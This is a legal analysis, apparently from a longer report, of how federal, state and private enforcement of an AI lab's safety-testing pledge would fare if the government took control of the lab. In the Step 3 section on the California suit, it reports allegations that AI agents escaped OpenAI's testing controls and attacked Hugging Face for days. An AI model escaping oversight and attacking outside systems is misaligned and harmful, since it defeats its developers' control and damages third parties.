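The strongest evidence that Section 5 does not automatically cover federal bodies is a law Congress passed in December 2006, two years after *Flamingo*. The law added several provisions to the section on lawsuits in the Postal Service title of the U.S. Code (Title 39).

Under subsection (d), the Postal Service "shall be considered to be a 'person'" for purposes of Section 5's ban on unfair or deceptive practices. The subsection also removes the Postal Service's sovereign immunity from suits in federal court over violations of that ban. Congress thus dealt with the law's reach separately from immunity, as the three tests in Step 1 do.

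Before 2006, the section had neither provision. It had allowed suits against the Postal Service since 1970, but the subsections that Congress replaced dealt only with who would represent the Postal Service in court and who would pay if it lost.

Congress applied the new ban on deception, in subsection (d), to the whole Postal Service, including its letter monopoly. In subsection (e), it applied the antitrust laws and Section 5's ban on unfair competition only to products outside that monopoly. Subsection (e) also covers other federal agencies that act together with the Postal Service on those products, but subsection (d) does not mention them.

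The Justice Department normally represents federal bodies in court, so government lawyers could have ended up on both sides of a case. Congress addressed this in subsection (g) by barring the department from representing the Postal Service in these suits and letting the Postal Service hire its own lawyers.

The 2006 amendment does not prove that Section 5 excluded the Postal Service before then, because Congress sometimes passes a law just to remove doubt. But Congress passed the amendment soon after the Supreme Court had read the word "person" narrowly, and it waived immunity as well. A judge deciding whether Section 5 covered a federal AI lab would surely ask why Congress had written such a provision for the Postal Service and not for AI, and the lab's lawyers would answer that Congress had not chosen to cover AI labs.

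### When the regulator and the lab answer to the same president

Even if Congress copied the postal provisions into a law on AI, the FTC might be unable to sue a federal lab. Federal courts decide only genuine disputes between opposing parties. The Justice Department's *Ability of the Environmental Protection Agency to Sue Another Government Agency* argues that a lawsuit between two executive agencies does not qualify, because it could be collusive and because the Constitution leaves it to the president to settle disagreements among his subordinates.

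The Justice Department (1989) took a similar view when the Air Force asked about fines from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which oversees the civilian use of nuclear materials. It concluded that the executive branch should internally settle any dispute over collecting the fines, because the law gave the attorney general sole control over enforcing them. It also concluded that Congress could not deprive the president of the chance to review a decision by an agency under his supervision. A regulator could still prevail if the president let its decision stand.

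For decades, independent agencies, whose leaders the president could dismiss only for a good reason such as neglect of duty, were an exception. In *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Federal Labor Relations Authority* (2009), the D.C. Circuit upheld the labour authority's order that the securities regulator compensate employees because it had introduced a new pay system before it finished bargaining with their union. Judge Brett Kavanaugh agreed but called a case between two executive agencies a "constitutional oddity". He wrote that the court could hear it only because of *Humphrey's Executor v. United States*, a 1935 decision that allowed Congress to protect the heads of some agencies from dismissal. Since the president did not fully control such agencies, they could be real opponents in court.

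*Humphrey's Executor*, which concerned an FTC commissioner, is no longer good law. In March 2025 President Trump fired the FTC's two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He told them their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities and did not accuse them of neglect or misconduct. Slaughter sued to get her job back. On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled against her 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter*. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the president must be able to remove FTC commissioners at will, and the Court overruled what remained of *Humphrey's Executor*. Kavanaugh, by then a justice, joined the majority.

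*Slaughter* did not decide whether one agency can sue another. But if the exception for independent agencies depended on *Humphrey's Executor*, as Kavanaugh wrote in 2009, the FTC has probably lost its best argument that it can sue a federal lab.

The FTC may still have a narrow route to court. When the Labor Department wanted to sue the Postal Service for dismissing a whistleblower, the Justice Department (2011) thought a court could hear the case because a private individual had a concrete claim and because the Postal Service's board had some independence from the president. An FTC case over the example lab's missing tests would protect consumers in general, so it would be harder to identify one person whose claim was at stake. Congress could try to give the lab an independent board, but that would work only if running an AI lab did not count as executive power. The Supreme Court left the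 limits of that term for later cases.

Presidential control also matters when the lab remains a company and the FTC has full legal authority over it. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the administration told the agency to reconsider investigations and orders that "unduly burden AI innovation". That December, the FTC cancelled an order against Rytr, a writing service that could generate fake customer reviews. The FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, had opposed the case as a commissioner, so he may not have needed encouragement, but the decision did follow the White House's instructions.

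A president's influence can also increase enforcement, as the investigation of Anthropic and OpenAI shows. Ferguson co-chairs the president's Super Intelligence Force, which announced in October that AI companies must report and fix security incidents immediately. Curi describes the investigation as one of several steps the administration has taken to show that it is firm with AI companies. But if the government owned one of those companies, the commissioners would know that every embarrassing finding would reflect on the administration too, and that the president could fire them.

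### If the lab has no consumers

Some government labs might not need a legal exemption from FTC enforcement, because the FTC protects consumers and these labs may have no consumers. A lab could give its model away or keep it for official use, though these are quite different situations.

Giving the model away would not remove it from the scope of Section 5, which covers practices "in or affecting commerce" and does not require a sale. Facebook had to pay $5 billion even though it did not charge its users. Businesses would probably build products on a free government model, and people would choose it over paid rivals partly because they trusted it. A false claim about testing could mislead them as much as it could mislead paying customers.

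The argument is much stronger for a model used only inside the government. Officials who use it are not consumers in the ordinary sense, and no member of the public decides whether to adopt it. The example lab promised to run its tests before release, so internal use might not break the pledge. This gap already exists for private developers, which use powerful models internally before they release them. A takeover would widen it if the new owner stopped selling models.

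Section 5 also bans unfair practices, which need not involve a misleading statement. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid, unless its benefits outweigh the harm. In principle, this could cover a dangerous untested model even after the lab had withdrawn its pledge. The current FTC seems unlikely to use the power this way. In the Rytr case, it rejected the idea that an AI tool is unlawful merely because someone might misuse it. The FTC would have a stronger case against a lab that released a model without tests it knew were necessary, but that case would still depend on what other people did with the model.

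### What the FTC could do about the example lab

If the example lab has become an executive agency, this lever almost certainly lapses. Section 5 probably does not cover the lab, no waiver clearly allows the case, and a court would probably refuse to hear one part of the executive branch sue another. The FTC's chair could still raise the missing tests with the president, who could order the lab to run them. But no outsider could require this, and the public might never hear about the disagreement.

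A government corporation would probably also escape FTC enforcement, unless its charter included something like the postal provisions. Section 5 covers corporations, but the FTC Act defines a corporation as a body that carries on business for its own profit or that of its members, so a lab whose charter required it to serve the public might not qualify. A charter that expressly applied Section 5, waived immunity and gave the lab its own lawyers would solve most of these problems. Even then, a court might never hear the case, because the president can now remove the commissioners at will.

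The FTC keeps its legal authority over a government-controlled company, because the lab is still an ordinary corporation that sells a product. Any FTC order from before the takeover would still bind it. But it is doubtful that the commissioners would enforce the law against a company their own president controlled. They would be most likely to act after a change of administration, when the new president could blame the untested release on the previous one.

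If the government holds only a small stake, the FTC keeps its full authority and most of its reason to use it. A government order to skip the tests would be a weaker defence in a deception case than in an injury case because, unless the order was secret, the lab could normally obey it and still tell customers that the tests had not been run.

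## Step 3: Ask what the states can still enforce

State attorneys general do not answer to the president, so they could still have reason to pursue a federal AI lab that the FTC left alone. Voters in most states elect them, and attorneys general from both parties sued OpenAI in 2026. They can use ordinary consumer-protection law against a broken safety pledge, and three states have passed laws that require the largest AI developers to follow their own published frameworks. The main obstacle after a takeover would be the Constitution, which limits what a state can do to the federal government.

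### The 2026 suits against OpenAI

Florida sued OpenAI on June 1, 2026 under its Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act, a state counterpart to Section 5. The Florida Attorney General's Office's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that the company advertised ChatGPT as safe and reliable when it was not. Examples include OpenAI's description of safety as "core to our mission" and its assurances to parents that the chatbot was safe for teenagers. The state also sued Sam Altman personally. It wants an injunction, damages, the surrender of profits and up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026).

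Later that month, OpenAI confirmed that it was cooperating with an investigation by a coalition of attorneys general, although *OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General* (Bloomberg Law, 2026) does not name the states. On October 14, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI separately under their own consumer laws. Much of their case concerns harm to children. Iowa's suit, for instance, focuses on missing warnings and restrictions (Opsahl, *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT*, 2026).

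One of the states' claims bears directly on safety pledges. They accuse OpenAI of misleading people into thinking ChatGPT undergoes adequate safety testing, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). OpenAI replied that it had built protections for children and would keep improving them.

The eight states suing OpenAI want financial penalties and court-ordered safeguards (Scripps News, *OpenAI faces lawsuits from 8 states over ChatGPT's impact on children*, 2026). Arkansas also wants a pause on testing advanced models (Stan, *Arkansas sues OpenAI, alleging it misled users about ChatGPT safety*, 2026).

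California followed in mid-November with a suit over how OpenAI tests its models. In July, AI agents running on OpenAI's experimental models had reached the public internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, for about two and a half days. In its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the California Attorney General's Office alleges that OpenAI had assured the public that it ran such tests under strict control and constant oversight, yet ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped. The office's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) says OpenAI knowingly worked without adequate safeguards. The state seeks penalties, an injunction, and abatement, which is an order to remove a public nuisance.

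These allegations are still unproven, but the California suit could matter for a lab that sells nothing to the public, because the alleged harm came from models still under test and the alleged victim was another company. A state could bring a nuisance claim over such conduct even if no consumer had relied on a promise.

The potential penalties are large. Florida says ChatGPT has millions of users in the state, so if a court counted one violation for each of a million users, the maximum penalty would be $10 billion. A court would be unlikely to order anything close to that, but states have obtained large settlements by acting together. In August 2026, Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement over teenagers' use of social media, which resolved claims by nearly every state. Attorneys general also have some influence through their agreements on OpenAI's restructuring, which Step 5 covers.

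### Three laws that make a framework binding

Under the new frontier-AI laws, a developer can be liable simply for not doing what its framework promised, even if no customer ever read the framework. California passed the first of these laws, SB 53, in September 2025. The copy in the AGORA database of AI laws, *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), says a large frontier developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The developer also must not make materially false or misleading statements about its compliance, although the law excuses reasonable statements made in good faith.

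A risk counts as catastrophic if a model could foreseeably contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades control.

New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) impose almost the same duties.

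| Law | Who can seek the fine | Maximum fine | When the duty to follow the framework starts | Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | State attorney general only | $1 million per violation | January 1, 2026 | 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act | State attorney general | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | January 1, 2027 | 72 hours |
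| Illinois's SB 315 | State attorney general only | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | January 1, 2028 | 72 hours |

Illinois's governor signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026, and most of it takes effect at the start of 2027 (Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026)). The framework duty and annual independent audits begin a year later (Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026)). The law sets no later date for its ban on misleading statements, so that ban probably applies from 2027. If the example lab released its untested model in early December 2026, only California could use one of these laws against it.

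The fines are small for these companies. The framework duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so a $1 million fine is less than 0.2% of a year's sales. New York originally set maximums of $10 million and $30 million but cut them to $1 million and $3 million before the law took effect (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act*). A finding that the lab had broken its own framework might hurt it more than the fine, particularly if customers or investors could use the finding in their own lawsuits.

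None of the three laws requires specific tests. A developer can change its framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A new owner could therefore drop the tests, release the model the next day and explain the change almost a month later. It would still have to publish a summary of its risk assessments when it released the model, so outsiders would probably notice that the tests were missing.

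The example lab did not change its pledge before releasing the model. If the promised tests were part of its published framework, the lab broke its duty to follow that framework as soon as it released the model, whether or not anyone was harmed. It might argue that these laws do not cover its promise to test for automated AI research, because that ability is not on the list of catastrophic risks. That argument would not excuse the missing tests for biological weapons, and probably not those for cyberattacks.

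### Whether the laws cover a government lab

All three laws regulate a "frontier developer", meaning a "person" who trains a frontier model. New York and Illinois define "person" with a list that includes companies and corporations and ends with "any other nongovernmental organization". This clearly excludes a federal agency. It probably excludes a government corporation too, because the word "other" suggests that every organisation on the list must be nongovernmental.

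SB 53 does not define "person", so the usual presumption that the word excludes the government would probably apply. The law's reference to contracts between "a federal government entity and a frontier developer" supports this reading, because it treats the two as separate.

A private operator of a public service may still count as a "person" under state law. In *Wells v. One2One Learning Foundation* (2006), the California Supreme Court held that public school districts were not "persons" under the state's False Claims Act, but that the private operators of publicly funded charter schools were. It also held that those operators could face claims under the unfair-competition law, which California is now using against OpenAI. By analogy, a company that ran the example lab for the government would have trouble claiming the government's exemption.

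The definition of a developer leaves another gap because it depends on who trained the model, not who released it. Suppose the example lab finished training its model and a federal agency then took the weights and released them. The old company would still be the developer, even though the agency released the model.

The revenue threshold would also exclude an agency that sells nothing, because money from Congress is probably not "gross revenues" in the ordinary sense. But a lab that stopped selling after a takeover would not fall below the threshold immediately, because the laws use revenue from the previous calendar year. If the lab earned $4 billion a year and ended all sales on June 30, 2027, it would have about $2 billion in revenue for 2027 and would still count as a large developer throughout 2028. The laws also count affiliates' revenue, so a government-controlled lab with few sales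 could exceed the threshold if the government controlled another AI company with higher revenue.

Developers below the threshold must still publish basic facts about each new model, report critical safety incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But the main fines in all three laws apply only to large developers, so an attorney general would need some other law to penalise a smaller one.

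### What the exclusion for federal activity removes

All three laws exclude the "lawful activity of the federal government" from the definition of catastrophic risk. For a private developer, this exclusion is fairly narrow. OpenAI, for example, would not have to plan for the armed forces lawfully using its models in a cyberattack, but it would still have to plan for criminals carrying one out through autonomous agents.

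If a federal agency ran the lab, its training and release of models could count as federal activity. The agency's framework might then have no catastrophic risks left to cover, even if a court somehow found that the law applied to the agency. The word "lawful" would help a state only if officials had broken a law that bound them. Skipping the promised tests would not by itself make the release unlawful, because a voluntary pledge is not such a law.

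Some reporting duties do not depend on the exclusion. A developer must report the theft of model weights or the loss of control over a model if either leads to death or injury. These duties could still matter for a private company working on a federal project.

SB 53 also does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a developer and a federal body. A federal contract that banned the promised tests would clearly create such a conflict, and one that required delivery before the lab could finish them might. A contract that didn't mention testing would not. The New York and Illinois laws have no equivalent clause.

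### Why a federal agency escapes state regulation

Under the constitutional rule of intergovernmental immunity, states may not regulate the federal government without its consent, so a state could not bind federal agencies just by rewriting its definitions to cover them. The rule goes back to *McCulloch v. Maryland* (1819), in which the Supreme Court stopped Maryland from taxing the Bank of the United States.

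Only Congress can give that consent, and it must do so very clearly. In *Hancock v. Train* (1976), Kentucky wanted federal facilities, including two Army bases, a uranium plant and Tennessee Valley Authority power stations, to apply for its air-pollution permits. The Clean Air Act required federal facilities to comply with state pollution requirements to the same extent as any "person", but the Supreme Court held that this wording did not clearly require them to get state permits. Congress amended the law the following year to include permits.

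New York and Illinois will soon have a requirement similar to Kentucky's. From January 2027, a large developer may not operate a frontier model in either state unless it has filed a disclosure statement and paid a share of the regulator's costs. A federal agency could refuse to do either, because no act of Congress subjects federal AI labs to state regulation.

Even a law that required federal labs to follow state AI rules might not allow states to fine them. In *Department of Energy v. Ohio* (1992), the Supreme Court held that Congress had not clearly accepted state fines for past violations of two federal environmental laws, although it had subjected federal facilities to much state regulation. Similarly, in *Ault*, the railroad case in Step 1, the government had to pay the worker's wages but not Arkansas's penalty.

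### Why a contractor may not escape

A private contractor does not automatically share the government's immunity from state law. In *Penn Dairies v. Milk Control Commission* (1943), the Supreme Court let Pennsylvania enforce its minimum milk price against a dairy that had sold milk to the Army for less. The rule made the Army's milk more expensive, but it applied to other buyers too. Twenty years later, the Court blocked California's milk prices for some military purchases because they conflicted with federal rules on competitive buying. A state rule can therefore apply to a contractor at first and stop applying when federal purchasing rules change.

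States may not single out federal contractors. A Washington State law presumed that work at Hanford, a former nuclear weapons site, had caused certain illnesses in workers there, which made it easier for them to claim compensation. The law covered only federal contractors' employees. In *United States v. Washington* (2022), the Supreme Court unanimously struck it down because it imposed costs on federal contractors that other employers did not face.

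The three frontier-AI laws would probably pass this test because they apply to developers above certain levels of computing power and revenue, whoever their customers are. If a state responded to a takeover by writing stricter rules only for federally backed labs, those rules would probably fail it.

A state also goes too far if its rules let it control federal work. In 2019, California passed a law to phase out private detention facilities. Federal immigration authorities relied on private companies for nearly all their detention space in the state. In *GEO Group v. Newsom* (2022), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, concluded that the law was probably unconstitutional when applied to those facilities. The law would have let California override the federal government's decision to use contractors, not just raise the cost of using them.

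The type of remedy could therefore decide a case against an AI contractor. A $1 million fine for breaking a published framework would slightly raise the cost of federal work, much as Pennsylvania's milk price did. An order to stop training a model for the Pentagon would be much more like California's detention ban. Arkansas can ask a court to pause OpenAI's tests today, but the same request would face a serious constitutional objection if OpenAI were running those tests on federal orders.

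Who owns the facilities also affects what states can enforce. *Goodyear Atomic v. Miller* (1988) concerned a federally owned nuclear plant in Ohio with a private operator. The Supreme Court wrote that such a plant is shielded from direct state regulation unless Congress clearly allows it. The injured worker in the case won because Congress had allowed the workers' compensation rule at issue. If the government bought the example lab's data centres and hired the lab to run them, the lab could use this precedent to resist state inspections or testing rules.

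### Can a state protect its own residents?

The best argument for continued state enforcement is that a government-backed lab selling chatbot subscriptions in Ohio is doing ordinary business there. Ohio would be protecting its residents from a misleading sales claim, not interfering with federal policy. The Supreme Court's reasoning in *Planters' Bank* (Step 1) supports this view, because a government that buys shares in a trading company does not pass its privileges on to the company.

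*United States v. New Mexico* (1982) also helps the states. The case concerned state taxes on companies that managed federal nuclear facilities. The Supreme Court held that a company shares the government's immunity from state tax only if the two are so closely connected that nobody could realistically view them as separate. The contractors failed that test, even though they spent federal money under federal supervision. A listed AI company with private shareholders and its own customers would probably fail it too.

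*McCulloch* shows the limits of this argument. The federal government owned only a fifth of the Bank of the United States, yet the bank escaped Maryland's tax because Congress had created it to carry out federal functions. So the size of the government's stake matters less than whether Congress has given the company a federal job. A lab that is 10% federally owned and chartered to build models for national defence could have a better claim to immunity than an ordinary commercial lab that is 60% federally owned.

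Congress could also override the states. SB 53 itself yields to any federal law that displaces it. The Trump administration has pushed for a single federal AI law instead of a patchwork of state ones, and *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026) describes the RAISE Act as in tension with that effort. Congress could override state laws without taking over a lab, but a government that owned part of one would have a financial reason to want them overridden.

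### What remains against the example lab

If the example lab becomes an executive agency, both state levers lapse. The New York and Illinois definitions exclude it, and California's probably does too. Intergovernmental immunity would block enforcement even if the states changed the wording, and it would also defeat a consumer-protection suit. An attorney general could still criticise the release publicly or ask Congress to act.

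A government corporation would probably escape the three frontier-AI laws, but it might still face some state lawsuits. In 2006, North Carolina sued the TVA over pollution from its coal-fired power stations, using the same kind of public-nuisance claim that Florida and California are now bringing against OpenAI. A federal appeals court rejected the TVA's claim of immunity in 2008, but overturned the state's victory on other grounds in 2010. By then the Clean Air Act expressly required federal facilities to follow state pollution rules, and no comparable law covers AI. A state would therefore need clear wording in the lab's charter, and a clause that only let people sue the lab might not be enough.

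A government-controlled company would normally remain subject to both levers, but conservatorship could change that. The 2008 law behind the takeover of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac exempts their conservator from state supervision and from penalties and fines. If Congress copied those provisions for AI, a state might not be able to punish the untested release while the conservator was in charge.

If the government took a minority stake in a lab, the states would keep nearly all their power over it. But they might not learn of the stake from the new disclosure statements, because New York and Illinois require listed companies to name only owners with at least 50%. If the lab stayed private but worked under government orders, the states could still act unless an order or federal contract required it to skip the tests. Even then, the states, like the FTC, could probably act if the lab falsely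 claimed to have run them.

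## Step 4: Ask whether injured people and customers can still sue

Injured people and customers could sue over a broken pledge even if the FTC and the states did nothing. After some takeovers, however, they would have to sue the United States. The laws that allow such suits cover carelessness, such as a postal worker's bad driving, much better than they cover a false promise or a deliberate decision to skip a test.

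### Suits against private AI companies today

By July 2026, about two dozen suits alleged that OpenAI's ChatGPT had guided people to suicide or other self-harm. Swift (2026), in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, reported that lawyers expected the number to reach 50 or more. A San Francisco court is handling many of them together. It began with twelve in February, according to the National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). Four more people sued in October, on the same day as the eight states in Step 3. Their lawyers expect those cases to join the others, according to Bernard and Hendrix (2026) in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*.

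In an injury suit, a broken safety pledge is usually evidence rather than a separate claim. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, for example, the family of a 16-year-old who died in April 2025 alleges in its *First Amended Complaint* that OpenAI compressed months of planned safety tests on its GPT-4o model into one week to launch a day before a Google event. The family contrasts this with the company's Preparedness Framework and its public pledge to devote 20% of its computing power to safety research.

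These allegations could help prove negligence in two ways if a jury believes them. A company that promises to test for a danger knows about it, and presumably considers the test a reasonable precaution. The jury could still find that the company took enough care, because a company's own rules do not set the legal standard.

The harder part is proving that the missing test caused the injury. In a suit over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University, the *Madison Askins complaint* (2026) alleges that OpenAI had cut back its safety testing in the months before the attack. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, OpenAI argues in litigation over the shooting that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the attack. Someone suing the example lab over a cyberattack would similarly have to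 show that the promised cyberattack test would have revealed the problem, and that the lab would then have fixed the model or held it back.

Many claimants also rely on strict product liability, which makes a manufacturer pay for harm caused by a defective product even if the manufacturer was careful. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) notes that courts may not extend this rule to language models, because they have usually treated software as a service rather than a product.

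A business customer could have a simpler case. If a hospital's contract required the example lab to test each model for cyberattack capabilities, the hospital would only have to prove the breach and its own losses. But a pledge on the lab's website does not automatically become part of the contract. Many commercial agreements exclude promises made outside the document and cap damages.

Judges can also order a private lab to do something. In April 2026 a California judge ordered OpenAI to keep a man's account suspended after his former girlfriend alleged that he had used ChatGPT to harass her, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026).

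### How a claim against the government works

If the lab became an executive agency, an injured person would normally have to bring a claim under the Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946. The Act makes the United States liable for a federal employee's negligence where state law would make a private person liable.

The claimant must first ask the agency for a specific sum, normally within two years of discovering the injury. The agency has six months to respond. If it refuses, the claimant has six months to sue in federal court, where a judge decides the case without a jury and cannot award punitive damages. The Act also limits lawyers to 25% of what they win in court, less than many charge in injury cases, so fewer lawyers might take an expensive case about AI.

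A current case shows how much a claimant would lose without the right to sue. Alice Carrier, a 24-year-old web developer in Montreal, died by suicide in July 2025 after confiding in ChatGPT for months. In the *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), her mother makes seven claims against OpenAI and Sam Altman. She argues, among other things, that Altman promised to do more on safety and then overruled his safety team. She wants a jury trial, damages and an order for better safeguards.

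If a federal agency had run ChatGPT, the two strict-liability claims would fail, because the Federal Tort Claims Act requires a negligent or wrongful act. Carrier could not get a jury trial or, under the Act, a court order requiring safeguards. She also could not sue Altman personally if he had been a federal employee doing his job, because the United States would replace him as the defendant.

She would then lose the rest of her case, because the Act excludes claims that arise in a foreign country. In *Sosa v. Alvarez-Machain* (2004), the Supreme Court held that this exclusion depends on where the injury happened, even if officials made the harmful decision in the United States. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* reports that the father of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon, is among those suing there. The same rule would defeat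 his family's claim. Because a chatbot has users all over the world, a takeover could end the claims of most of the people the chatbot might harm.

Members of the armed forces face a separate bar because the Supreme Court held in *Feres v. United States* (1950) that they cannot use the Act to sue for injuries connected with their service. A soldier hurt by a faulty military AI system therefore could not sue the agency that built it, even if the agency had been careless.

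### Why a false promise gives no claim

The Act also excludes any claim "arising out of" misrepresentation or deceit, which is what many people would want to allege about a broken pledge. In *United States v. Neustadt* (1961), a couple paid too much for a house because a federal appraiser had carelessly overlooked its defects. The Supreme Court held that the exclusion covered careless misstatements as well as deliberate lies, so the couple recovered nothing.

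The exclusion does not cover every case that involves a false statement. In *Block v. Neal* (1983), a federal agency had lent a woman money for a new house and undertaken to supervise the builders. The house had serious defects, and the Supreme Court let her sue because her claim was about the poor supervision, not about anything the agency had told her.

Under this distinction, the pledge could be more useful to a bystander than to a customer. A bank that chose the example lab's model because the lab had promised to test it would be suing over a false statement. A bystander whom the model injured could cite the pledge as evidence that the lab knew what careful testing involved, even if they had never heard of the pledge before the injury.

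### When skipping a test counts as policy

The bystander would still have to overcome the discretionary-function exception, which protects policy judgements even if officials made them badly. The Supreme Court set out a two-part test in *Berkovitz v. United States* (1988):

1. Did the official have a choice? If a federal statute, regulation or policy told the official exactly what to do, the exception does not apply.
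2. If there was a choice, was it the kind of judgement that the exception protects, meaning one based on social, economic or political policy?

The case is unusually similar to that of the example lab. Kevan Berkovitz was a baby who caught polio from an oral vaccine. His family alleged that one federal agency had licensed the vaccine without first receiving the required test data, and that another had approved a batch that did not meet safety standards. The Court unanimously let the case proceed. Officials had no discretion to issue a licence without that data, so the exception could not protect them if they had done so.

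*United States v. Gaubert* (1991) made the second part harder for claimants. Federal regulators had become closely involved in running a struggling Texas savings institution, and its former chairman blamed them for his losses. The Supreme Court held that even day-to-day management decisions can be protected. If the rules give officials a choice, courts presume that they based it on policy. The test is whether the decision was open to policy analysis, whatever the officials actually had in mind. The Court gave careless driving on an official trip as an example of conduct that has nothing to do with policy.

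A decision to release an AI model early would be easy to defend under *Gaubert*. Officials could say they had weighed the risks against competition with China or the model's value to hospitals. The claimant would have a stronger case if the agency had decided to run the tests and an engineer had then tested the wrong version by mistake.

The lab's old pledge would not by itself remove the agency's discretion, because a private company's promise is not federal policy. If the agency adopted the pledge as a binding rule, the effect would depend on the wording. A rule that said "No model may be released until staff have completed these three tests" would leave the agency no choice. If the rule required only "appropriate" testing, or let the director waive the tests, the agency could still rely on the exception.

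A mandatory rule would let claimants sue again, but they would still have to prove negligence and causation under state law, and a breach of a federal rule is not automatically negligence. Precise safety rules also expose the government to lawsuits, which gives agency lawyers a reason to keep the rules vague.

### Contract claims and the sovereign-acts defence

A customer can avoid the misrepresentation problem by suing for breach of contract, which does not require alleging a false statement. Under the Tucker Act, a business can sue the United States for breaking a contract, usually in the Court of Federal Claims in Washington. Ordinary federal courts can also hear claims of up to $10,000, which would cover most individual subscribers' claims.

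Under the Act, a court can generally award money but not order the government to perform. A hospital could recover what it lost by relying on an untested model, but the court could not make the agency run the tests. The hospital would also need a real contract, signed by an official with authority to make it.

The government has an extra defence when one part of it stops another from keeping a promise. In *Horowitz v. United States* (1925), a buyer of surplus silk from the War Department said the department had agreed to ship it promptly. But the United States Railroad Administration, then running the railroads, had banned silk from freight trains, and the silk arrived late, after its price had fallen. The Supreme Court held that the government was not liable as a seller for its "public and general" acts as a sovereign.

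The sovereign-acts defence is much weaker if the government acts mainly to escape its own promises. In the 1980s, federal regulators persuaded healthy savings institutions to take over failing ones by promising them favourable accounting treatment. Congress then banned that treatment, which ruined some of the buyers. In *United States v. Winstar* (1996), the Supreme Court held the government liable for breaking its contracts. The leading opinion rejected the defence because so much of the new law's effect was on the government's own obligations.

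If Congress banned certain dangerous tests at every U.S. AI lab, the agency could probably rely on *Horowitz*. If officials cancelled the tests only at the government's own lab because the tests were delaying a release, the case would look much more like *Winstar*.

### When the evidence is secret

Someone with a valid claim may be unable to prove it, because the state-secrets privilege lets the government withhold evidence if there is a reasonable danger that disclosure would harm national security. Records of tests of whether an AI model can help with biological weapons or cyberattacks are obvious candidates.

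The modern form of the privilege comes from *United States v. Reynolds* (1953). An Air Force B-29 bomber crashed in Georgia in 1948 while testing secret electronic equipment. Nine men died, including civilian engineers, and three of the widows sued under the Federal Tort Claims Act. When the Air Force refused to hand over its accident report, even to the judge, the trial court ruled for the widows. The Supreme Court reversed without reading the report, and the widows settled for less than the trial court had awarded.

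The Air Force later declassified the report, and a victim's daughter found it in 2000. It contained no technical details of the secret equipment, but it showed that the Air Force had not fitted heat shields that its own technical orders required to reduce the risk of engine fires. The families tried to reopen the case, but a federal appeals court refused in 2005. The court found that the government had not clearly lied, because its claim of secrecy could have referred to the aircraft and its mission more generally.

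Under *Berkovitz*, a claimant now needs evidence like the missing heat shields, which show that officials broke a mandatory order. At a government AI lab, the only proof of such an order could be classified. The facts of the example lab's release are undisputed, which removes part of this problem, but the claimant would still need technical records to show what the tests would have found.

### The people downwind of the Nevada nuclear tests

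The United States exploded about 100 nuclear devices above ground in Nevada between 1951 and 1962. Fallout drifted over towns in Nevada, Utah and Arizona while officials assured residents that they were safe. The lawsuits that followed are the best precedent for negligence claims against a government that develops a dangerous technology itself.

In *Allen v. United States*, nearly 1,200 people sued over cancers and deaths. The trial judge, Bruce Jenkins, selected 24 claims to decide first. In 1984 he found the government liable in ten of them because officials had negligently failed to monitor the fallout properly and to warn people about it. He accepted that the decision to hold the tests was protected as policy, but he thought this protection didn't cover carelessness in carrying them out.

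A federal appeals court reversed his decision in 1987. Congress had told the Atomic Energy Commission to protect public health, but had not specified which warnings to give or how to measure the fallout. The court held that these choices were discretionary too, so the government was immune even if officials had been negligent. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

*Allen* was decided a year before *Berkovitz*, but the result would probably be the same today because a general duty to keep people safe does not remove discretion. Most AI safety pledges contain more general duties than precise ones.

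The victims could not sue the private contractors either. In 1984 Congress allowed people injured by contractors in the testing programme to bring claims only against the United States. The government replaced the contractors as the defendant and then relied on its own immunity, which left injured people with nobody to sue.

Congress eventually paid many of them anyway. In the Radiation Exposure Compensation Act of 1990, it apologised to the victims and offered $50,000 to people who had lived in certain areas downwind and later developed listed diseases. They did not have to prove negligence or that fallout had caused their illness. Congress let the programme lapse in 2024, then revived it in 2025 and raised the payment to $100,000.

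The first payments came about four decades after the first test. A similar fund for AI would also be harder to design, because fallout causes a identifiable set of diseases in areas that can be mapped, whereas an AI model could contribute to anything from a suicide to a bank theft.

### Companies that follow government orders

A private lab under government orders could argue, as in Step 1, that it did only what officials required. The Supreme Court narrowed this defence twice in 2026.

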